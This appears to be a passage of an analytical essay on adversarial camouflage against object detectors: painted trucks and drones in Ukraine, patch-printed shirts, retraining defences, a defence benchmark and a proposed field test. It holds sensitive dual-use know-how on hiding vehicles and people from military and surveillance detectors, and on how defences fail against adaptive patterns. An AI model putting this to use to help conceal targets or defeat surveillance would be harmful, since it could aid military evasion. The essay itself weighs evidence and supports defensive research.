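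Newdick takes Moore's remark as confirmation of what the tyres were for. Libertad Digital goes much further and writes that American officials confirmed that the tyres did confuse the vision models in Ukrainian cruise missiles. Moore's quoted words don't support that. She spoke about computer vision models in general, gave no test figures and did not claim that a missile had missed a bomber. A senior official with access to military tests may well have had results in mind, so her remark deserves some weight. But she said only that some models have difficulty, not how often they fail or whether anyone had trained them on aircraft with tyres.

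Tyres are also a poor proxy for paint, because they are solid objects that cover much of the wing and roughen its edge, so they work partly like a camouflage net. An image-matching weapon does not need retraining in the usual sense, because its owner can replace the stored picture with a newer one that includes the tyres.

### A shirt in front of a camera

An outside observer did see the detector's output for Simon Weckert's printed shirt. Weckert, a Berlin artist, made the shirt in response to police cameras with object recognition at the city's Kottbusser Tor subway station. Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, describes standing in front of a camera connected to a large screen, where a green box labelled "PERSON" surrounded him. The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself, came back when he took it away, and disappeared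 again when he repeated the move.

The person, the camera and presumably the light stayed the same, so the shirt must have caused the change. But Koebler held it up like a poster instead of wearing it. He did not compare it with an ordinary flowered shirt or a plain cloth of the same size, either of which would also have hidden his chest. The detector was a version of YOLO, but the article omits which version, the confidence threshold, the distance and the number of attempts. It reports no failures, which means little because the artist set up the demonstration himself. When Wu and colleagues tested printed shirts under varied conditions, their best design succeeded only about half the time against the detector it was made for.

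Weckert told Koebler that he starts with a random pattern, changes it step by step and checks YOLO's confidence score for a person. PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You’re Not Human* quotes him as believing that the strong colour transitions excite the network's early layers and the overlapping shapes break up the body's outline. He may be right, but a pattern found by trial and error can work for reasons its maker does not know, and he offers no experiment to separate the two effects.

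He says he cannot promise that the shirt works at Kottbusser Tor, because the police have not disclosed which software their cameras run. He also does not expect one design to last: "Every time there's a new YOLO, a new pattern will come out." Koebler adds that many earlier designs by other artists no longer work because surveillance software has improved.

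## Retraining when the detector has seen the pattern

Simon Weckert expects each new version of YOLO to defeat his shirt, and most of the experts who commented on the striped trucks expect retraining to defeat the paint. Whether they are right depends largely on which pictures the detector's owner trains on.

### Training again on ordinary photographs

Wu and colleagues attacked four detectors, then retrained them from scratch and tested the old patches on the new weights. The table gives AP for people, using the patch computed against each detector's original version. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, show how much further the computed patch lowered AP than a plain grey one.

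| Detector | Original, grey patch | Original, computed patch | Retrained, grey patch | Retrained, computed patch | Lost to optimisation, original | Lost to optimisation, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50-C4 | 45.9 | 24.5 | 49.6 | 24.5 | 21.4 | 25.1 |
| R50-FPN | 50.0 | 23.5 | 50.8 | 19.6 | 26.5 | 31.2 |
| YOLOv2 | 48.0 | 10.7 | 47.1 | 7.5 | 37.3 | 39.6 |
| YOLOv3 | 65.6 | 17.8 | 57.5 | 36.1 | 47.8 | 21.4 |

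On three of the four detectors, optimisation reduced AP slightly more after retraining than before. On YOLOv3, its share of the AP loss fell by more than half. The YOLOv3 patch may have partly exploited weaknesses specific to the original weights, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the YOLOv2 patch, which wasn't fitted to YOLOv3's weights, also lost a third of its advantage over grey on the retrained YOLOv3. The retrained YOLOv3 also had a lower AP on uncovered people (74.5, down from 81.6), so the two versions probably differed in more than their random start.

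These results don't show that the concealment lasts, because the new training data contained no pictures of the patches. Nothing in that data trained the detectors to rely less on the features that the patches reverse.

### Synthetic pictures of nets, branches and covers

In September 2026, Stein and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO and Radboud University published a test of retraining a detector on examples of camouflage, using ordinary military coverings rather than computed patterns. They started with GroundingDINO, a detector already trained on several large general image collections, and trained it further on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles, 24 for each of 15 classes.

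The researchers then added synthetic camouflage with two image-editing models, Qwen and Flux. Each training set drew on 1,080 edited pictures. They repeated the original photographs to keep the edited ones at a chosen share of the mix. They trained every version three times to measure how much scores varied between runs, and never trained the detector on a real photograph of a camouflaged vehicle. The table gives the average AP, with edited pictures making up a quarter of the mix unless the row lists a different share.

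| Pictures added to training | Bare vehicles | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Flux | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned, half the mix | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

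Qwen's pictures recovered 13.1 of the 29.8 points of AP that camouflage had cost. The detector remained about as accurate on bare vehicles.

Training on pictures with black bars, which served as a control, raised AP by 5.8 points even though the bars look nothing like camouflage. A detector's owner can therefore improve it without knowing what the enemy's covering looks like. Realistic pictures helped more, especially with foliage, where training on Qwen's pictures gave an AP 15.6 points higher than training on the bars. Mixing the two did no better than using Qwen's pictures alone, apparently because the detector learned as much about partly hidden vehicles from the edited pictures as it could from the bars.

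The AP of 69.9 probably overstates the method's benefit a little, because Stein and colleagues compared several proportions of edited pictures on the camouflaged test photographs and then focused on the best one. AP was 61.5 when Qwen's pictures made up half the mix and 54.9 when they made up all of it, slightly below the score without any. Flux's pictures alone gave a far lower AP, 30.0 on camouflaged vehicles and 28.4 on bare ones. The researchers explain that the detector learned flaws left by the editing software, which real photographs don't contain.

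Multi-spectral covers, which leave most of the shape visible, are the closest of the three to paint and film. At first, the added pictures lowered AP from 75.4 to 70.9 with Qwen's pictures and to 66.5 with Flux's. The researchers say neither model could reproduce these covers from a written description, probably because the models' own training pictures included very few of them. Bad imitations may not be the only cause, since black bars also lowered AP, to 71.2. Training on partly hidden vehicles may be poor preparation for a cover that hides little.

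To improve the imitations, the researchers took 14 real photographs of vehicles under multi-spectral covers, none of them from the test set. They had Qwen remove the covers, giving 14 pairs of pictures, and then trained a small addition to Qwen to put the covers back. With pictures from this fine-tuned version, AP rose to 76.5, and to 79.8 when those pictures made up half the mix.

Fine-tuning evidently repaired most of the harm done by the poor imitations. It is less certain that it beat adding no pictures at all, because the test set had only 69 photographs of multi-spectral covers and the three runs behind the 76.5 had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Even black bars reached 77.3 at half the mix. AP over all camouflage also dropped to 64.9 in the setup that scored best on multi-spectral covers.

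In the TNO tests, the best training mix for each covering recovered 62% of the loss under foliage, 55% under netting and 39% under multi-spectral covers. This is the opposite of what theory suggests, which is that retraining should help more against multi-spectral covers than against netting because they leave the vehicle's shape visible. The comparison is rough, though, because the synthetic multi-spectral pictures were the least realistic and the researchers could find test photographs of these covers for only four vehicle classes, compared with seven for foliage and netting.

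The study also does not show how many vehicles the detector missed before and after retraining. Its main difficulty was telling similar armoured vehicles apart, so the higher AP mostly reflects classifying vehicles more accurately. Stein and colleagues tested only one detector and caution that others may not improve in the same way.

### Retraining on computed patterns

In *DOEPatch*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2023) retrained detectors on computed patches meant to hide people. They computed each patch against two or three detectors at once, repeatedly giving more weight to whichever detector still found people best so that the patch wouldn't specialise in fooling the easiest one.

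They pasted each patch onto 120 photographs of people with known bounding boxes. They added these photographs to the original training data of YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN and retrained a separate copy of each detector for each patch. They then tested each copy on 180 other photographs with the same patch. They call this adversarial training, but they did not recompute the patches while the detector learned, so each copy was retrained on a fixed pattern. In the table, "gap" is the difference in AP between people with and without the patch, calculated from the published scores.

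| Detector | Patch computed against | AP with patch, before | AP with patch, after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | YOLOv2, YOLOv3 | 26.2 | 87.8 | 63.1 | 4.3 |
| YOLOv3 | YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN | 42.3 | 90.3 | 47.0 | 2.9 |
| YOLOv3 | All three | 47.9 | 89.0 | 41.4 | 1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | YOLOv2, YOLOv3 | 64.8 | 87.5 | 28.0 | 5.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN | 47.2 | 81.1 | 45.6 | 12.2 |
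| Faster R-CNN | All three | 48.5 | 82.0 | 44.3 | 11.3 |

Retraining closed between 73% and 97% of the gap. The largest gain was on YOLOv3, whose AP with one patch rose by 61.7 points. (The paper's text says 64.67, which doesn't match the scores in its table.) The same retraining also raised AP on people without a patch, from 89.3 to 92.2.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the patch covering things up, whatever its pattern. Before any retraining, Tan and colleagues found that patches of random noise and plain blue lowered AP by 1 to 2 points on YOLOv3 and by 3 to 7 points on two versions of Faster R-CNN. On YOLOv3, then, little of the optimisation's effect can have survived retraining. On Faster R-CNN, two of the three optimised patches still lowered AP by 11 to 12 points after retraining, more than a blank patch would explain. Retraining used only 120 pictures per patch, so it is unclear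 whether further training would have removed the rest.

Humphreys thought that Ukrainian developers would need thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles. The DOEPatch result suggests that far fewer can be enough, but it involved pasted patches, which are always flat and face the camera. A detector probably needs more examples of a painted truck, because the truck looks different from every side.

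The experiment has no control for the retraining itself, such as a detector retrained on the same 120 photographs without a patch. Training on photographs from the same collection as the test photographs could have raised every score somewhat. The effect is probably small, since AP on people without a patch rose by at most 4 points.

A more serious limit is that Tan and colleagues used pictures with digitally pasted patches for both training and testing. They also printed the patches on T-shirts, but did not run the retrained detectors on photographs of the shirts. A detector retrained on perfect digital copies of a pattern may do worse on a creased and badly lit print, although the print also misleads detectors less to begin with. Before retraining, the most effective shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv3 in 34% of pictures taken from 2 to 4 metres away, and in a test with YOLOv2 no shirt worked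 from 8 to 10 metres.

For vehicles, Zhang and colleagues report that adversarial training with their PhyCamo patterns makes detectors more robust. They put the scores from before and after training in an online supplement and don't state the size of the improvement in the article. Their claim agrees with the DOEPatch result but adds little support for it.

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) tests how well a vehicle pattern transfers between detectors. The pattern, printed on film for a 1:18 scale model, had success rates of 66% to 73% across three groups of detectors. Good transfer doesn't show that those detectors would keep relying on the same features after training on labelled pictures of the pattern.

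In simulations from the 1:18 model study, a pattern computed for an SUV still worked when it was moved onto a sports car and a minibus. An army could therefore use one design for its whole fleet, but photographs of any one vehicle would then show the other side's developers the pattern on all of them.

### The pattern as a giveaway

Retraining can make a camouflaged object easier to detect than it would be without the pattern. Computed patterns and bold stripes are rarer and more distinctive than green paint, so a detector can learn to recognize them.

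Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial YOLO*, built a detector on this principle, called Ad-YOLO. They added a "patch" class to those that YOLOv2 already scores for each candidate box, and left the rest of the network's structure unchanged. In the training pictures, a person carrying a patch had two labels, one for the person and one for the patch, so the detector had to keep finding the person as well as the patch.

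To make the class cover a variety of patches, the researchers computed patches against YOLOv2, retrained it on pictures of them, and computed new patches against the retrained version. They repeated this until they had four versions of the detector. Patches from different versions looked very different. The researchers saved 200 patches and used 160 to train Ad-YOLO. Training a detector took four days on four graphics processors, and computing a patch took a day on one.

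Ad-YOLO detected the patches with an AP of 83.9, nearly as high as the 86.9 it scored for people without patches. When people carried patches from the training set, its AP for people was 78.7, and it was almost as high with patches left out of training. By comparison, a patch computed against ordinary YOLOv2 lowered that detector's AP from 88.1 to 33.9. Adding the extra class lowered AP for people without patches by only about 1.2 points, and the average over the 20 ordinary classes by 0.7.

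Even Ad-YOLO lost about 8 points when people carried patches it had seen in training. There was no plain patch for comparison, so it is unclear how much of that loss came from covering the body.

Adding a second class for the camouflage pattern helps because an object then goes unreported only if the detector misses both the object and the pattern. Suppose 100 painted trucks pass a camera, and the detector fails to recognise 40 of them as trucks and fails to recognise the paint on 20. With the "truck" class alone, 40 trucks would go unreported. With both classes, about 8 go unreported if the two kinds of failure are unrelated, and as many as 20 if they have the same cause, such as distance.

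A simpler defence is to check the picture for a patch without detecting objects. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021) point out in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* that most patches are large and have a texture that doesn't match the rest of the picture. An ordinary classification network can therefore learn to separate patched pictures from normal ones. At a building entrance, such a network could reject the picture and call a guard. On a drone, even an alarm that only signals a patch would be useful, because it tells the operator where to look.

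Designers can respond by making patterns less conspicuous. Zhu and colleagues compute small patches that match the texture around them, and Fang and colleagues restyle a vehicle to resemble its surroundings. But both fit the pattern to one picture. Findings by Athalye and colleagues suggest that a pattern has to be more conspicuous to hide a truck from many directions, so a retrained detector could probably recognise it easily.

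Detecting the pattern helps find vehicles only if similar patterns are rare elsewhere. Project Ploughshares researcher Branka Marijan's warning about logos on civilian vehicles applies here. Ad-YOLO's small loss of accuracy doesn't rule out the problem, because Ji and colleagues measured how well the detector still found ordinary objects, not how often it reported a patch on a printed shirt or an advertisement. Where hardly any vehicles carry the pattern, false alarms could outnumber real detections even if the false-alarm rate is low.

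### Pictures of objects that the detector missed

Retraining a detector on a pattern requires labelled pictures of it, and these are harder to collect when the pattern works. Suppose 1,000 painted trucks pass a detector and it reports 300. These will mostly be the easy ones, which are close to the camera, well lit or seen from a side where the paint works badly. If the system saves only the scenes in which it found something, the next training set will contain those 300 trucks but few of the 700 it missed, which are the most useful for retraining.

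Missed trucks can also make the detector worse. A saved picture may show a car that the detector reported next to a painted truck that it missed. If nobody draws a box around the truck, training treats that part of the picture as background and penalises the detector for finding anything there, so the detector learns to ignore painted trucks.

The experiments avoid this problem. Tan and colleagues pasted patches onto pictures that people had already labelled, as did Ji and colleagues. Stein and colleagues came closer to facing it, because they used a version of GroundingDINO to draw the boxes on their edited pictures. They kept every box that scored above 0.35 and covered at least 5% of the picture, and took the vehicle's class from the original photograph. They then looked through the results and corrected false and missing boxes. This was manageable because they knew that every picture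 showed a vehicle, usually a large one, whereas someone reviewing hours of drone video doesn't know which frames show one.

A detector's owner has several ways round the problem:

- In video, the detector may miss a truck in most frames and find it in a few. Software can follow the truck backwards and forwards from those frames and label the rest.
- If a drone carries a thermal camera as well as an ordinary one, a truck found in the thermal picture can be labelled in the ordinary picture too.
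- Once the owner has a few good photographs of the pattern, a renderer can put it on a model of the vehicle. Liang and colleagues used 20,000 simulated pictures to compute their camouflage. Retraining could use the same kind of pictures, and a simulator knows exactly where the vehicle is in each of them.

Each of these requires someone or something to notice the pattern first. Striped trucks are easy to notice because they stand out to people, and they appeared in public photographs within days of the first reports. Noticing would take longer if the pattern looked ordinary to people, or if nobody checked the detector's video.

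## Retraining when the pattern then changes

Changing the pattern after a detector has been retrained restores concealment only if the retraining doesn't carry over to the new pattern. Some researchers test this with patterns they left out of the retraining. Others compute a new pattern against the retrained detector, which is a harder test. Nearly all of these tests use patches or clothing on pictures of people, so applying the results to painted trucks is partly guesswork.

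### A benchmark of patch defences

The largest comparison is the 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. They used 13 published attack methods to compute 94 patches against 11 detectors, and pasted the patches onto photographs of people to make 94,000 pictures. They then tried 11 defences. Without a defence, AP50 for people averaged 30.7.

Most of the defences leave the detector unchanged. They look for the patch, blank it out or smooth it over, and pass the cleaned picture to the detector. The table gives AP50 for nine of them, on average and for the worst combination of attack and detector.

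| Defence | What it uses to find a patch | Average AP50 | Lowest AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Generative model | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | Segmentation network | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | Patch detector | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | Abrupt changes in texture | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Ad-YOLO | Patch detector | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | Segmentation network | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | Areas with unusually irregular detail | 58.9 | 19.0 |
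| Zmask | Unusually strong signals inside the network | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | Generative model | 56.2 | 12.0 |

The lowest scores matter more than the averages, because an attacker who can choose among patterns will choose one the defence handles badly. Speed also limits the choice of defence. PAD, for example, needed about 30 seconds per picture, which is far too long for a drone in flight.

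The other two defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but only if the number and size of the patches stay within limits fixed in advance. Film over a whole truck would almost certainly exceed any such limit. In a test with a single patch, AP50 was 68 to 71 with these two defences, compared with 86 or 87 with the best of the others.

Blanking out the pattern is a poor defence against full-surface camouflage. Zheng and colleagues found that defences located large patches more reliably than small ones, yet average precision for people was lower afterwards, probably because erasing a large patch erases too much of the person. Erasing the pattern on a wrapped truck would leave little except the windows and wheels. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of whether software can recognise a new pattern than of whether it can recover the object underneath.

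The researchers also printed 30 of the patches and photographed them with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, from different angles and under five levels of light, taking 540 frames in all. The defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of straight ahead, where AP was 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. Brighter light weakened the patches and helped the defences. Defences that did well on digital images mostly did well on these photographs too, but PAD did worse than many others because it often mistook people for patches and removed them.

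The test has 18 frames per patch, spread over all those conditions, so it can rank the defences only roughly. It also doesn't separate patches that a defence was trained on from new ones.

### Patches left out of training

Zheng and colleagues then retrained three of the defences on 60% of their pictures, leaving two types of patch out of the training set. These were AdvCloak, which comes from the method that Wu and colleagues used for their posters and shirts, and AdvTshirt, which was also designed for clothing. The table shows AP50 for people before and after retraining. The first pair of columns gives the average of the published scores for five types of patch that were in the training set.

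| Defence | Trained types, before | Trained types, after | AdvCloak, before | AdvCloak, after | AdvTshirt, before | AdvTshirt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61.0 | 73.9 | 4.2 | 71.3 | 34.3 | 64.5 |
| Ad-YOLO | 67.6 | 74.2 | 18.3 | 22.4 | 8.2 | 37.5 |
| NAPGuard | 76.2 | 85.6 | 52.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 | 70.9 |

The researchers report an average improvement of 15.09 points across all three defences and all seven types of patch. The mean gain was 9.6 points on the types used in training and 28.7 on the two held-out types. Scores for the held-out types started much lower and had more room to rise, and a single result, SAC's gain of 67 points on AdvCloak, accounts for much of the difference. The larger gain therefore does not show that training helps more with unfamiliar patches.

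After retraining, every defence still did worse on the held-out patches than on those it was trained on, so a new pattern kept some advantage. The gap was 6 points for SAC, 14 for NAPGuard and 44 for Ad-YOLO.

The scores on trained types are weak evidence of how the defences handle changed patterns. Sixty per cent of 94 patches is not a whole number, so the researchers can't have divided the pictures strictly by patch. At least some of the test pictures must show patches that also appeared in the training pictures, worn by other people.

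Zheng and colleagues warn that a defence trained on a narrow range of patches may overfit, learning what those patches look like and missing others. SAC is an example, as it was trained on 55,000 pictures, all with square patches of one size computed in one way. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), who introduced SAC in *Segment and Complete*, reported that it generalised well to attack methods it had not been trained on. But in the benchmark, SAC in its original form left AP50 at 4.2 against AdvCloak.

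The new training set held at most 56,400 pictures, about as many as Liu and colleagues had used, so SAC probably improved more because of the variety of patches than the number of pictures. Part of the gain may also come from the new pictures resembling the test pictures more closely, since the same team made both.

This suggests that the owner of a drone's detector would do better to collect or generate many different paint schemes than thousands of pictures of the current one. *IPG* (2025) proposes a faster way to generate varied patches for this purpose.

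### Recognising the patch without finding the object

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, studied the most extreme case of narrow training, a system that has seen only one patch. They pasted each of ten patches onto 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from COCO. For each patch, they trained software to sort pictures into "patched" and "clean", then tested it on new photographs with the same patch and on photographs with the other nine.

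With the patch used in training, the best combination of methods was right 99% of the time. With unfamiliar patches, the best average accuracy was 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. If a test contains equal numbers of patched and clean pictures, guessing is right 50% of the time, so the system had learned something general from a single patch, but it still got at least one picture in five wrong.

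Accuracy on the training patch was a poor guide to accuracy on the others. The combination that scored 99% was among those that lost most when the patch changed, and a different one scored highest on the new patches. Kumar and Agarwal warn that such high scores "can provide a false sense of security". Results also depended on which patch was used for training. With the best-performing combination on COCO, accuracy on the other nine patches was 73% after training on one patch and 86% after training on another. An owner who trains on the first paint scheme to appear cannot choose one that generalizes well.

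The software only checks whether a picture contains a patch. It doesn't draw a box around anything, so the results don't measure how often a detector finds the object behind the patch. The ten patches were made to fool image classifiers, and they lowered AP by only 3 to 4 points on five object detectors, so they hid little to begin with.

### New patterns computed against the defence

Adaptive attacks are a harder test than the held-out patches because they are designed to beat a particular defence. When Zheng and colleagues ran adaptive attacks, many of the defences lost much of their benefit. SAC was easy to get past, while PAD was largely unaffected.

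They suggest two reasons why some defences held up better. The first is that a defence may be so complex, or use so much randomness, that it is hard to calculate which change to the pattern would defeat it. That protection may last only until someone finds a better way to do the calculation. The second reason is that some defences, such as Zmask and Jedi, detect properties that a patch needs to work. This protection looks more durable, because a patch redesigned to lack those properties is also weaker.

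Patches made to look like ordinary pictures show a similar trade-off. They were the hardest to recognise, but they also hid people least. The benchmark included some made with the method of Lin and colleagues, and several defences hardly raised AP against them. But even with no defence, AP50 was 71 to 73 with these patches, compared with 34 to 44 for three conspicuous types.

None of this shows what happens when the detector has been trained to withstand new patterns, which Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested in *PBCAT*. Their adversarial training keeps recomputing patches against the detector and places them on objects in the training pictures, concentrating on the spots where they disrupt detection most. It also adds faint changes across the whole picture. The researchers then computed new patterns against the trained detector, with full access to its weights.

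The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP50 for detecting people. The square patch was pasted onto photographs. The two clothing patterns, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, covered the outfit of a computer-generated person. AdvCaT imitates the shapes of ordinary camouflage cloth.

| Training or defence | Photographs, no pattern | New square patch | Generated person, no pattern | New AdvTexture | New AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
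| Ordinary training | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ad-YOLO | 90.0 | 39.0 | 90.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

A newly computed pattern could still lower the specially trained detector's AP, but by far less. The clothing patterns brought AP almost to zero on the detector with ordinary training, but lowered it by only 32 and 36 points on the specially trained one. There was no control outfit with an unoptimised pattern, so some of the remaining loss could come from the clothes looking strange.

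Ad-YOLO gave almost no protection in this test. It had performed well against held-out patches in Ji and colleagues' own test, but those patches came from the same process as the training patches, and none was computed against the finished Ad-YOLO. A held-out test can therefore greatly overstate the protection a detector gives against an attacker who has access to it.

Li and colleagues also trained a version on square patches alone, without the faint changes to the rest of the picture. Its AP50 was 1.6 against new AdvTexture clothing and 0.8 against AdvCaT, hardly better than with ordinary training. Resistance to patches did not carry over to patterns that cover a whole surface, which suggests that the many existing patch defences may not work against a wrapped vehicle.

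The method's success varied between detectors. On FCOS, AP50 against the new patterns was 58.0 for the patch, 55.1 for AdvTexture and 26.0 for AdvCaT. On DN-DETR, a transformer, it was 56.3 for the patch, 16.8 for AdvTexture and 56.8 for AdvCaT. A camouflage designer who knows which detector is in use could therefore pick the type of pattern it handles worst.

In four videos of people wearing real clothes with such patterns, the specially trained Faster R-CNN detected the people in most frames, while the ordinary one often missed them. But these clothes already existed, so nobody had designed their patterns to fool the new detector. The videos are evidence that it resists unfamiliar printed patterns, but they don't show whether it resists patterns adapted to it.

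A detector's owner can also add a check that requires no retraining. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes one based on the observation that a patch pushes an object's candidate boxes below the confidence threshold but seldom erases them. The software finds these weak candidates and inserts a small picture, for example of a zebra, close to each. The picture is designed so that the detector finds it in a normal scene but misses it when a hostile patch is near. If the detector misses the picture, the software raises an alarm.

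The system can randomly vary the type and position of the picture it inserts, so the designer of a pattern can't prepare for one particular check. In tests on 688 images, adaptive patches did not completely bypass the system, though many may still have succeeded. The system warns of an attack but doesn't necessarily recover the object.

All of the adaptive tests assume that the pattern's designer can examine the detector. Feng and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that attackers can often learn about a system through reverse engineering. An army might do this if it recovered a drone with its software intact. Otherwise, it has to design a pattern against a different detector and rely on it transferring to the drone's, or paint a new pattern by hand and see whether the trucks are attacked.

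### Repainting against retraining

Todd Humphreys expects the painters of the striped trucks to respond to each round of retraining with a new pattern. Two findings complicate this prediction and favour the detector's owner.

First, computed patterns can lose their advantage over random ones when recoloured, as the Voronoi patterns did. Anyone who wants to change the colours of a computed pattern therefore has to compute a new design, print it and apply it to every vehicle.

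Hand-painted stripes are much easier to change, but such changes are probably also the easiest to prepare for, because training on varied designs may already cover the next one.

The second finding is that synthetic pictures can replace many of the real ones. Stein and colleagues needed only one graphics card to edit theirs. Using synthetic pictures could shorten the wait for the thousands of images that Humphreys thought retraining would need. Stein's team did not time the process, so the number of days saved is unknown.

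Published training times vary widely. Liu and colleagues trained the first version of SAC in about three hours on one graphics card, then spent another eight hours on ten cards making it more robust. For comparison, they also adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, which took about 32 hours per pass through COCO, or 320 hours for ten passes. The method of Li and colleagues brings the computation needed for adversarial training close to that of ordinary training by using each round of calculation to update both the patches and the detector.

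The delay includes the time the owner needs to collect pictures, train on them, check the new version and install it on the drones. Feng and colleagues consider retraining not always feasible, because rebuilding and redeploying an established model is expensive.

### An illustrative model of the race

A simple model shows how these delays interact. All of its numbers are invented. Suppose that a new paint scheme appears every T days, that the owner installs an updated detector d days after each change, and that a share c of new schemes fails from the start because earlier training already covers them. Suppose also that a scheme either works fully or not at all. The share of time for which the paint works is then

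f = (1 − c) · d / T, as long as d is no greater than T.

If the paint changes every 30 days and the detector update follows 10 days later, the paint works a third of the time. That falls to a sixth if earlier training already covers half of new schemes.

| Days between paint changes | Days until the update | Schemes already covered | Share of time the paint works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | None | 1/3 |
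| 30 | 10 | Half | 1/6 |
| 30 | 3 | None | 1/10 |
| 30 | 3 | Half | 1/20 |
| 90 | 10 | None | 1/9 |
| 10 | 10 | None | All of it |
| 10 | 10 | Half | 1/2 |

If painters change the camouflage as quickly as developers retrain the detector, each update arrives just as the pattern it was trained on disappears. Retraining then helps only if it carries over to new patterns. A detector's owner who expects frequent changes should therefore put more effort into training on varied patterns and less into reacting to each new one.

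The model overstates the benefit of repainting because it assumes the whole fleet is repainted overnight. If repainting is instead spread evenly over 20 days, and the update comes 10 days after the first repainted truck appears, a truck painted on day 1 gets about nine useful days and a truck painted after day 10 gets none. The average is 2.5 days per truck. If each truck keeps its paint for 30 days, the paint works for a twelfth of that time rather than a third.

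Nor does paint simply switch from working to useless. If a scheme raises the miss rate by 30 percentage points before the update and by 5 points afterwards, the average over the 30-day cycle is

(10 × 30 + 20 × 5) / 30 = 13.3 points.

Only the 5 points that remain after the update count as durable concealment. The rest comes from using patterns the detector hasn't been trained on, so it lasts only as long as the painters keep changing the design.

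The share c also depends on whether the painters can test their designs on the detector. If they can't, c is the proportion of their designs that fail. If they have a working copy of the detector, they can discard the failing designs before painting, which pushes c towards zero. Adversarial training helps in this case by making even the best remaining design less effective.

Nobody appears to have published the data needed to compare the pace of repainting with the pace of retraining for the trucks in Ukraine. Photographs show that the designs vary, but not how often a given unit repaints its trucks or how long it takes to repaint a fleet. Brave1's spokesman gave RFE/RL no specifics, so we don't know how long it takes to get from the first sighting of a design to updated software on the drones, or what share of drones fly with the latest version. No public figures exist for how many new designs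 an existing detector already handles, or for the miss rate before and after an update.

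## The field test that would show durable concealment

A controlled field test could measure how often detectors miss a vehicle with any given covering, before and after retraining. Researchers have already tried most parts of this test separately. Wu and colleagues printed control patterns, Di and colleagues wrapped a full-size car, and Stein and colleagues retrained a detector on synthetic camouflage. A combined test would record five coverings on the same model of vehicle and run five detectors on the recordings.

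### Five coverings

| Covering | Compare its miss rate with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Factory paint | – | – |
| Plain repaint in one colour | Factory paint | New colour and matt surface |
| Control pattern in the computed pattern's colours and contrast | Plain repaint | A busy, unfamiliar surface |
| Hand-painted dazzle | Control pattern | Bold shapes chosen by a person |
| Computed pattern | Control pattern | Optimisation |

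All four repaints should have the same finish and cover the same parts. The film on test cars left the tyres bare, whereas the Russian painters covered them. If only the dazzle truck had painted tyres, nobody could separate the effect of the stripes from that of the painted tyres.

The random patterns in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* are a good model for the control because they differ from the computed patterns only in how the cells are arranged. A field test should use several random patterns, since any one might work unusually well or badly. The researchers write that checking whether such patterns hide anything physically "requires controlled, ethics-approved studies".

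Using five vehicles of the same model would avoid the week's gap between coverings in the Peugeot test. The crew should swap the coverings between vehicles halfway through, in case one vehicle is easier to detect for another reason, such as a roof rack or a layer of dust.

### Five detectors on the same recordings

- The original detector, which the designers used to compute the pattern, shows the most that the pattern can be expected to do.
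- A detector of another design, trained on different pictures and never used to compute the pattern, shows how well the pattern transfers. This is closest to what a truck crew faces.
- The original detector retrained without exposure shows how much of the effect depends on one set of weights.
- The original detector retrained with exposure, on labelled pictures of the tested covering, shows whether the concealment is durable.
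- The original detector retrained on a varied family of patterns, with the tested ones left out, shows whether repainting would still help against an owner who has prepared for it.

Every detector can run on the same recordings, so testing another takes more computing time but no more flights, and differences between detectors can't be due to changes in the weather. The recordings can also be used to test detectors released later.

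The retraining pictures have to come from different days and places than the test pictures, and preferably show another vehicle, or the detector may learn to recognise the test track. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) took a similar precaution in *APRICOT*, a public collection of photographs of printed patches. They set aside six patches for developing defences and 54 for testing them, and different people photographed the two groups.

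Extra training on military trucks could improve a detector even if none of the new pictures showed the pattern, so every version should receive the same number of new pictures, say 1,000. The version retrained without exposure to the pattern gets 1,000 pictures of trucks in factory paint. For the other versions, pictures of patterns replace some or all of these.

The versions should also train for the same length of time. Stein and colleagues trained each of theirs for about 64,800 rounds, whatever the size of the training set, but kept the saved copy of each that scored best on uncamouflaged vehicles. They acknowledge that this is not the best way to choose a copy for camouflaged vehicles, and suggest stopping every version at the same point instead. Scores also varied between repeated runs of the same training, so a single run is not reliable.

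### Matched passes and blind scoring

A pass is one flight of the drone past one vehicle along a programmed route. A block is five passes on the same route within about an hour, one for each covering. The order should be random but balanced, so that over five blocks each covering is tested once in each position. Otherwise, one covering might always be tested when the sun is lower, which could bias the comparison.

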